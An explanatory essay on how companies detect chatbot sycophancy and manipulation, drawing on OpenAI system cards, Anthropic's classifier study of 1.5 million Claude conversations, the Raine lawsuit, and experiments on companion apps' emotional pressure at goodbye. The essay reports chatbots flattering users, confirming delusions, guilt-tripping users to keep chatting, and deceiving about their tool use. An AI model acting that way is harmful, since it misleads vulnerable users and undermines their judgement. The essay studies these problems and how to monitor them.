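The version that OpenAI restored, a late March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as one of them. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and it presumably was compared with HH. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone gains in maths, science and coding. If the extra thumbs signal was new in April, as the second account implies, it can't have caused the flattery in GG.

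GG had been in use for about a month without a public outcry as large as April's, but there had been warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told The New York Times that this put the behaviour "on our radar".

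The emails described conversations the writers thought were incredible, so a triage system that sorts messages by anger would put them at the bottom. They reached someone with authority because the writers had addressed the chief executive directly. If the writers had used the feedback buttons under the chat instead, they would most likely have pressed the thumbs-up, and their enthusiasm could have become training data.

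OpenAI couldn't tell from its own monitoring whether the emails described a handful of odd cases or a common pattern, because it was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Employees had raised the underlying worry in 2020, when they argued over whether the companion app Replika, which ran on OpenAI's technology, should be allowed to form emotional bonds with vulnerable people. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

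### Measuring flattery in live traffic

OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, reports measurements of sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI had missed in April. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of real replies in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

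The live figures are more valuable because they come from what people really asked. They show a large relative fall in flattery, but OpenAI published no starting rate, so we can't tell how much was left. A 69% fall would leave about 1.2% of GPT-4o's replies sycophantic if the starting rate was 4%, but about 0.12% if it was 0.4%. OpenAI also labelled the figures preliminary and gave no margin of error. It counted single replies, so it might have missed a conversation in which every reply was only slightly too agreeable.

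OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal, but it doesn't say whether the same scoring method produced the published results. If it did, the results would miss any kind of sycophancy that the method missed in training. Suppose the method penalised "You have a rare gift" but not "If you are still at the hospital on Monday, your father was right about you." Training would remove the first kind of sentence and leave the second, and the live measurement would show only the improvement. For factual errors, OpenAI compared its automated grader with human judges, who agreed with it 75% of the time. It reports no such comparison for sycophancy.

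OpenAI's later *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes live measurements for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not for sycophancy. According to the addendum, the estimates have wide error bars because bad replies on these subjects are very rare and A/B tests are fairly small. Offline and live results can also differ. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the offline tests, which use long and difficult conversations, but better in live traffic.

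In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a deception rate from real traffic but did not include sycophancy in its safety results. Monitoring software that read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers flagged GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive in 1.6% of that traffic. The count included invented facts and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, which overlap with manipulation, but also lies about which software tools the model had used.

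OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy section either, but it does describe a test based on user reports. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, removed identifying details, and checked whether the new model still made such mistakes. It could do the same with conversations that users flag as manipulative, if its feedback form had a label for them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship, opens with the seven points that the company considers most important about the launch's safety, none of which is about flattery. The new misalignment monitoring it describes covers uses in which the model operates software tools, so it apparently would not cover a plain conversation about whether to resign.

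OpenAI could estimate the missing rate of sycophancy with a technique it already has. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used conversations with an earlier model to predict how often the new one would break particular rules, and estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with the harassment policy. Publishing a similar estimate for sycophancy with each release would let outsiders see whether the problem was returning.

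No outside group appears to have checked the 69% and 75% figures, which would require access to ChatGPT's traffic. In November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave almost no detail about what its internal "Production Benchmarks" tested. Outsiders have tested related behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, but it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These results support the claim that GPT-5 was safer, but they don't confirm OpenAI's numbers.

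Public sycophancy benchmarks are not a ready substitute, because a ranking from any single one is hard to trust. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a benchmark that measures how readily models give up an answer when a user objects. The models caved at every strength of objection, so the behaviour is real. But much of a gap that SycEval had attributed to the timing of the objection came from whether the objection named a particular answer. Even the position of a formatting instruction changed how often models caved. Such details can change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

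### The opposite complaint

The release of GPT-5 also set off a protest from people who wanted GPT-4o back. When an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models with no transition period (Willison, 2025). One customer wrote on OpenAI's forum, in a *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, that customer support had promised in June that no existing model would be removed. Users told OpenAI that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend.

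Users filled Altman's Reddit question session with complaints about GPT-4o's removal. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how the company reversed its decision within days. On 8 August Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much its qualities mattered to people. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. OpenAI announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and those 15 days were short notice for people who talked to it every night.

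The August protest may have had causes other than manipulation by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's defenders had lost a working tool overnight. The software that chose between GPT-5's models had also broken on launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some customers may just have liked GPT-4o's writing. But the complaints give no way to tell these people from users who had come to depend on its flattery, and both groups would ask for the same thing.

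Altman's test for how long to keep the old model was to "watch usage", which cannot separate them either.

In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

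In both April and August, OpenAI changed course within days of loud public complaints, first to reduce flattery and then to bring back a model known for it. How fast a company responds is therefore a poor guide to whether it is protecting its users. Someone has to judge what the complainers want and whether it would be good for them.

### Flags without action

A company can also detect a problem and fail to respond adequately, as Adam Raine's parents allege OpenAI did. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot presented itself as uniquely understanding and drew him away from his family. If so, that was manipulation as well as a failure to handle a crisis.

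According to the complaint, as Tech Policy Press summarises it, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence scores above 50% and 23 with scores above 90%. His parents say OpenAI could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that the company's systems "tracked but never stopped".

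OpenAI denied blame for Raine's death in a November 2025 court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described significant risk factors from years before he used ChatGPT, and that his full chat history showed the death was "not caused by ChatGPT".

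The alleged flags seem to conflict with the finding that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm. Both could be true if software scored messages automatically but no team had the job of looking for people in danger. In that case, the flags would have been accurate, but no one would have used them to help.

The scores also show that a company judging messages one at a time can miss a pattern across an account. If the confidence scores were well calibrated, so that nine in ten messages scored at 90% really concerned self-harm, then at least about 100 of the 181 higher-scoring messages were genuine (23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5 ≈ 100). Any single message might be a false alarm, but it is very unlikely that all 181 were. Counting flags by account would have put this account near the top of any list.

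Even a prompt response to those flags would have caught manipulation only by accident, because the software scored messages for whether they were about self-harm, and a reply can turn a teenager against his family without mentioning self-harm. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents if their children indicate that they plan to hurt themselves.

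### Why these cases give no rate

Incidents like these are good evidence of where a reporting system fails, because they show a particular warning and how people responded to it, but they are useless for estimating how often it fails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Dividing 50 by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then gives one in 16 million, but that figure mainly reflects how many cases reporters could find.

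The published record is also skewed toward problems the public noticed. OpenAI explained the April update because the public had noticed it, and wrote no comparable account of GG. If testers have ever stopped a flattering update before release, there is probably no public record of it. Outsiders also don't know how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless, so being right in April doesn't show how reliable their instincts are. Estimating how common manipulation is requires a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody complained about.

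## Scanning real conversations: how often harmful influence appears and how users rate it

For the paper *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations that people had with the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, whether or not anyone had complained. Sharma and colleagues looked for three forms of disempowerment potential in them. In reality distortion, the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In value judgement distortion, the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, the user lets it make personal decisions or write personal messages.

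### How software read 1.5 million conversations

The researchers used Clio, a tool in which language models read the sampled conversations and people see only totals and summaries of groups of conversations, so nobody at Anthropic read the conversations themselves. The work had four stages.

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, throws out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user has malicious aims. Its instructions tell it to keep anything doubtful. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
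2. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rates each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of distortion. It also rates four conditions that could make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and readiness to treat it as an authority. If the potential for distortion is at least moderate, it looks for signs that the user adopted a false belief or acted against their own values, such as an expression of regret.
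3. Opus 4.5 writes a short description of how the user and the chatbot behaved.
4. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together. A language model then summarises each group, using typical phrases in place of exact quotations.

This protects users, but it also prevented the researchers from opening a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right. They noticed some errors only through the summaries. Among conversations flagged because the user treated Claude as an authority, one of the most common patterns was the reverse, in which users made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that the summaries did not always reflect the conversations accurately.

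### Rare overall, common in talk about relationships

The table gives approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column counts conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted the belief or acted on the advice.

| Form of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
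| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, had severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues estimate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

In the severe cases, Claude often confirmed what people already suspected. Some users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". It told others that they really were prophets. In some moderate cases, people asked whether a glance or the timing of a text message meant love, and Claude assured them that it did. Claude distorted reality most often through flattering agreement and rarely by inventing things outright.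 In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the user built on each confirmation.

Conversations about personal subjects carried far more risk than those about software development. The paper reports that about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, though Anthropic's description of its chart gives about 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for society and culture, and also for healthcare and wellness. It was under 1% for software development, although that subject accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

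The 8% rate for conversations about relationships includes moderate cases and all three forms, so it should be compared with a rate of 0.9% to 1.9% for all subjects, rather than with the 0.076%. The range depends on how often the forms overlap. The rate for relationships was therefore roughly four to nine times the average. A company with limited staff would find more cases by sampling those conversations than by sampling everything.

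The table's final column probably understates the harm. Somebody who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues also point out that most users who adopted a false belief went on believing it, so they saw nothing to regret.

### How far to trust the labels

The first stage threw out more than 92% of the sample, so Sharma and colleagues checked how many relevant conversations it had lost. They ran both the screening model and the full classifiers on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screening model kept almost 90% of those that the full classifiers marked as moderate or severe on any scale. That is a good result for a filter that uses little compute, but it was measured against another Claude model's classifications, so the test could not detect kinds of manipulation that both models missed.

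To check Opus 4.5's labels, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. More than 95% of the model's labels were within one severity level of the person's, but only 74% matched exactly.

The within-one-level test is lenient because there are only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would pass on all but the severe ones. Rating a moderate case severe, or the reverse, also passes, even though the published rate of 0.076% depends entirely on where the line between those two levels falls. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors alone would equal 0.041% of all conversations, more than half the published rate. Severe cases wrongly rated as moderate might offset them, but 50 conversations are too few to tell.

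Anthropic had been more thorough in an earlier study of emotional conversations. For Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people practised on 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then labelled 100 more. They agreed with Claude on more than 80% of labels in every category. However, their questions, such as whether Claude had pushed back against the user, were easier. Judging how far a conversation might distort someone's values is much harder, so it should involve more human raters, not fewer.

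The labels for harm that had taken effect had the weakest support. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the classifier's instructions until its output matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many of them in such a large dataset. This is a good argument that false alarms were rare among harmless conversations, but it doesn't show that most flags were right. If a classifier flags 0.048% of conversations and the real rate is 0.01%, most of its flags are wrong, even though it labels nearly all conversations correctly.

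Having Claude judge Claude is also risky. If Anthropic's training has biased its models toward a particular kind of flattery, the model that replies to users and the model that grades the replies may share that bias. Sharma and colleagues presented the study at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, but its reviewers presumably had no access to the conversations either. They warn against treating the results as precise. The safest conclusion seems to be that severe cases are rare, probably around one in a thousand, and that they cluster in personal subjects.

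### Why this is not a count of manipulation

Disempowerment potential and manipulation overlap, but each includes cases the other leaves out. In one group of conversations flagged as moderate, people had Claude write whole news articles for them to publish. They had handed over the work, but nobody had exploited their judgement. A conversation in which Claude helps a shy person word a message to a date could be flagged for the same reason.

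The classifier could also miss plain manipulation. It might give no more than a mild rating to the cruellest sentence, "If you are still at the hospital on Monday, your father was right about you." That sentence confirms no factual belief, and a severe rating for value judgement distortion requires a user who systematically hands moral questions to the chatbot. Dana hadn't asked for a verdict. If Claude had instead told her, "You have a rare gift, and this bakery is going to thrive," the rating for reality distortion could be higher. The instructions treat confident claims about the unknowable as a warning sign and count a financial decision above $10,000 as high-stakes, so her $12,000 in savings would help to push the rating up to moderate.

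Under the rating instructions, a conversation also counts as less severe if the user argues back. This makes sense for estimating the risk to the user, since someone who resists is less likely to be deceived. But it is the wrong rule for finding out whether a chatbot manipulates people, because the chatbot made the attempt whether or not the user resisted.

Anthropic says that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for the verdicts and scripts that Claude gives them. Users did nearly always seek the moral judgements they received, and they rarely objected to them. But asking for reassurance doesn't make a false reassurance honest. A person who fears that her family is plotting against her, and asks Claude whether she is crazy, has revealed a vulnerability. If Claude tells her the plot is real because she seems to want agreement, it exploits that vulnerability, even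 though she raised the subject. Anthropic is right that many flagged conversations were not manipulation, but we can't identify them just by checking whether the user asked for the response.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that about 6% of a random million Claude conversations sought personal guidance. A classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

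Nine per cent of 6% is about 0.5% of all conversations, or roughly seven times the rate of severe reality distortion potential. Different definitions could explain that gap even if Claude did not become worse between December and April. The April classifier counted ordinary flattery, while the 0.076% covers only cases as serious as confirming a delusion. The definition matters at least as much as the number, because a company could truthfully publish either figure as its rate of harmful influence.

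### From a survey to an alarm

A scan that estimates how often something happens is not necessarily accurate enough to pick out individual conversations for staff to read. That depends on its precision. If b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table applies this to a million conversations, assuming 90% recall. The false-positive rates are also assumptions because Sharma and colleagues did not publish one.

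| What the alarm looks for | Base rate | False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential, all subjects | 0.076% | 1% | 684 | 9,992 | 6% |
| Severe reality distortion potential, all subjects | 0.076% | 0.1% | 684 | 999 | 41% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, relationships only | 8% | 1% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |

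To reach 90% precision on the severe cases, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in about 13,000 harmless conversations. Proving such accuracy would take a lot of human review. Even to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a much looser standard, a company would need people to check about 3,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags.

Anthropic's classifiers must have had a false-positive rate below 1%, because they rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion, including any flagged by mistake. If half of those flags were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be only 0.038%, but precision would be just 50%.

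Restricting the alarm to conversations about relationships makes it much more precise, partly because the base rate is higher and partly because the last row also includes moderate cases. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for distortion generally became more common as the user's vulnerability, attachment or dependence increased, so a company could also start with those users. But this would miss people like Dana, who is employed, coherent and talking about business.

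An inaccurate classifier can still be useful for comparing versions of a model. Suppose a new version doubled the base rate from 0.076% to 0.152%, and the classifier kept its 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate. In a million conversations, the number of flags would rise from 10,676 to 11,353. Most flags would still be false, but an increase of 677 is far larger than chance would normally produce in samples of that size. Staff could then investigate the new version even if they had identified few of the people it affected.

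Comparing the number of flags between versions works only if the classifier makes mistakes at a constant rate. If the new version only wrote in a warmer style, and this raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 1.07%, the number of flags would rise by the same amount. Someone would have to check a sample of flagged conversations from both versions to tell whether harmful influence had increased.

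### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether users dislike such conversations. They ran the same classifiers on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each full month. Users had given a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all these conversations.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms of distortion. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average only when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that was not really theirs, and many of those users had expressed regret.

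If users rate a fault more favorably than average, staff who read only thumbs-down conversations will see less of it than staff who read rated conversations at random. Suppose 20% of all rated conversations get a thumbs-down but only 15% of the distorting ones do (the 15% is invented). A sample of thumbs-down conversations would then contain a quarter fewer distorting ones than a random sample of the same size. Companies that use ratings to detect problems would catch more by also sampling thumbs-up conversations, especially those about relationships or health.

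Thumbs-downs would still help staff find people who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, a serious harm that might otherwise go unnoticed. But staff might wrongly conclude from these cases that users generally notice harmful influence. Using the ratings as a reward signal is more dangerous, although in a separate test one of Anthropic's preference models neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged distorting replies.

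The contrast between false beliefs and regretted actions partly results from how the researchers defined them. They treated telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" as one sign of a false belief, and a person who writes that will probably press the thumbs-up. They treated "I regretted it instantly" as a sign of a distorted action. The classifiers were therefore, to some extent, sorting users by satisfaction before anyone looked at the ratings. The finding about adopted judgements is weaker still, because Sharma and colleagues had found no real example to check that classifier against.

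The results for potential harm, rather than signs of actual harm, don't have this problem, but they have others. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might approve because Claude fixed her CV and overlook what it said about her husband. Nobody rated an alternative answer, so the same person might have preferred a franker reply. Rating is also voluntary, and people often do it because something went unusually well or badly.

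Timing could also explain some of the difference in approval. Approval of all conversations averaged about 78% from October 2024 to May 2025, and about 83% from June onwards. Distortion potential became more common during 2025. If two thirds of the conversations with that potential came from the later months, they would average about 81% approval, above the 79.8% baseline, even if users were indifferent to distortion. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject, but they combined the months. Comparing conversations within each month would show whether a real preference remains.

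Even if it disappeared, the data would still be evidence against relying on complaints. If users found distortion both obvious and unpleasant, approval should have fallen sharply, and there is no sign that it did.

### Why the rise during 2025 has no clear cause

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew over the year, and grew fastest after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, and Sharma and colleagues don't rule out that the rise happened because these models were more sycophantic. But the rise continued over several months, and a release alone should cause a more sudden change. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next.

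Part of the increase in distortion may come from a change in what people talk about, since personal subjects made up a growing share of the rated conversations. This can't explain all of it, because distortion also increased within the riskiest subjects. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The classifiers detected a marked increase in vulnerability, and the general population is unlikely to have become that much more vulnerable in a year.

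The rate may also have risen because users changed which conversations they rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 400 are about code and 20 involve distortion, a rate of 2%. Claude then gets better at programming, so users have less reason to complain about its code and rate only 200 coding conversations. If nothing else changes, the rate rises to 20 in 800, or 2.5%, even though the number of cases involving distortion is the same. In the actual data, software development did shrink as a share of rated conversations.

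Anthropic could not settle the question with ordinary conversations because it keeps them for only a limited time. It keeps rated conversations much longer, but they are a poor substitute. In August 2025, about 1% of them showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, compared with 0.048% of the random sample in December. The months differ, but a twentyfold gap suggests that the people who rate conversations, or the conversations they choose to rate, are far from typical. To learn whether a new model is worse, a company should scan a small random sample every month and keep the totals, which it can do without keeping the conversations.

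### OpenAI's estimates and the heaviest users

OpenAI has published its own rates, but for emotional attachment. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One example is a user who seems attached to the chatbot at the expense of family, friends or obligations. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

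These figures describe the user's state, not what ChatGPT did to cause it. A lonely person might become attached to a chatbot that did nothing wrong. OpenAI judged the replies separately and estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory ones in such conversations by about 80%. As with its sycophancy figures, it didn't say how common these replies were in live traffic before the update.

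OpenAI acknowledges the base-rate problem and says it has to accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, but it doesn't publish its recall or false-positive rate. If its system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users who weren't attached, and OpenAI didn't correct for this, about two thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. Clinicians also sometimes disagreed about whether replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

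The Anthropic and OpenAI rates can't be ranked because Anthropic's is per conversation, while OpenAI's are per user and per message. The choice of unit can greatly change the result. If every conversation carried an independent 0.076% risk, someone who had 50 conversations would have about a 3.7% chance of at least one severe case. But the risk is probably concentrated in fewer people. Sharma and colleagues couldn't measure this because they looked at each conversation in isolation.

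*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) followed individual users. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations, and the researchers stored only the labels, linked to an internal user number.

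The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak to ChatGPT aloud. In one analysis of about 6,000 heavy users, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if ever. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide these people, because if 1% of users went from emotional cues in 10% of their conversations to 50%, the average across all users would rise by just 0.4 percentage points. MIT Media Lab also warns in its summary that the effects on this small group may not show up in overall trends.

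Phang and colleagues also had a check that the Claude study lacked, a short survey in ChatGPT in which 4,076 people answered questions about themselves. Among the roughly 400 heavy users whose answers could be matched with enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the labels reflect something real, but survey volunteers may not be typical, and considering a chatbot a friend doesn't prove manipulation.

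A 28-day trial completed by 981 people came closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of daily conversation. The engaging voice gave more emotional cues than the neutral one, but users didn't consistently respond with more of their own. A company that scanned only the chatbot's side for warmth would therefore learn little about its effect on users. Participants who used ChatGPT most reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But they chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have caused their dependence or resulted from it.

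In the trial, the software flagged a conversation if any one message triggered a classifier, which makes long conversations more likely to be flagged. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages would have about a 39% chance of being flagged. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this in a further analysis. Any company scanning for slow manipulation would have to do the same, because it most needs to examine long conversations.

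If a company linked labels to accounts, it might also notice Dana's nightly requests for agreement, and nobody would need to read the conversations until the mild flags had built up. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns, and it suggests studying disempowerment at the user level. OpenAI has worked on recognising danger from signals spread across many messages, but only for self-harm and harm to others.

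Outside researchers have begun to get some access to this kind of data. In a pilot in April and May 2026, Anthropic ran analyses they had designed on its users' conversations, after its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received results from a similar number of programming sessions. If Anthropic's rate of 0.076% is right, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 with severe reality distortion potential, enough for an independent team to roughly check that rate.

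## Experiments on whether people notice that a chatbot is manipulating them

Experiments can give better evidence of whether users notice manipulation than thumbs-up ratings or classifier labels, which don't show this. They compare a manipulative chatbot with one that behaves differently and ask people what they thought of the chatbot. The results depend heavily on the tactic, because people resent some kinds of manipulation at once and thank the chatbot for others.

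### Pressure at the moment of leaving

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps such as Replika respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in six apps, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies applied emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

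The researchers then tested the tactics by paying 1,161 participants to chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies. One was a wish for a calm and peaceful day, and the other five used tactics from the real apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with an imaginary app that ended with one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table shows results from both experiments. The third column covers only people who sent Jessie at least one more message.

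| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Showed discomfort or pushed back | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | Not coded | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 4.1% | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 6.4% | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 10.9% | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 20.8% | 70.0 | 62.1 |
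| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 32.6% | 73.8 | 67.3 |

Replies that begged users to stay or tried to restrain them would produce complaints. One participant answered "Are you threatening me?" But the hint about one more thing kept people chatting for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after the neutral farewell, and made them no more inclined to quit or criticise. A company that A/B tested the six replies for engagement and complaints would choose the hint. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the chat any more than the comparison group did.

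When De Freitas and colleagues asked, participants rated all five tactics, including the hint, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. The researchers suggest that tactics like the hint escape scrutiny because people don't perceive them as harmful. Users may therefore notice that the hint is manipulative but decide not to report it. The experiment may also have understated how much people resent the hint, because the neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now" rather than a friendly goodbye.

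Users' politeness can also hide a problem from staff who read transcripts. Among the people who kept talking to Jessie, 42.8% replied politely and 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. One reassured the needy version of Jessie that "You have been more than enough". A company looking for this kind of pressure should therefore search for users who say goodbye more than once, because a search for angry users would miss most of them.

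Visible pressure may also be a poor way to change minds. In an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues on chatbots with hidden goals, participants were less likely to move toward the chatbot's view in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt because the participant was already resisting. But if the pattern is causal, user complaints would draw attention to tactics that do relatively little to change beliefs.

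### Flattery, which people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, compared advice on personal conflicts from a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. The sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair the conflict. But in two experiments, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. In a real product, users would probably have given the company positive feedback about most of the harmful advice.

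The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how that person might see it. A user can't easily object to this omission. For example, someone told that she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding is unlikely to ask why the chatbot didn't mention her sister.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more flattery earns more approval. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. One put accuracy ahead of agreement but was told to stay respectful, one was the model's default, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic. They first tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for wrong answers. The accurate version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

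They then had 200 people talk to one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, participants rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47. They were less satisfied with the accurate version than with any of the others, and they trusted it less than the default. This suggests that users might complain most about the most reliable version.

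Participants didn't knowingly choose a less accurate chatbot, because the policy questions had no agreed right answers and the factual test was separate. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. If the problem is tone, a company might win back approval without losing accuracy by training its model to disagree more kindly. If people dislike being contradicted at all, a company that trains on ratings will keep having to choose between approval and accuracy.

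The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default. One possible explanation is that the default was already sycophantic. On test questions with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The other possible explanation is that about 50 people per version were too few to detect a small difference, as the estimates for respect had a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

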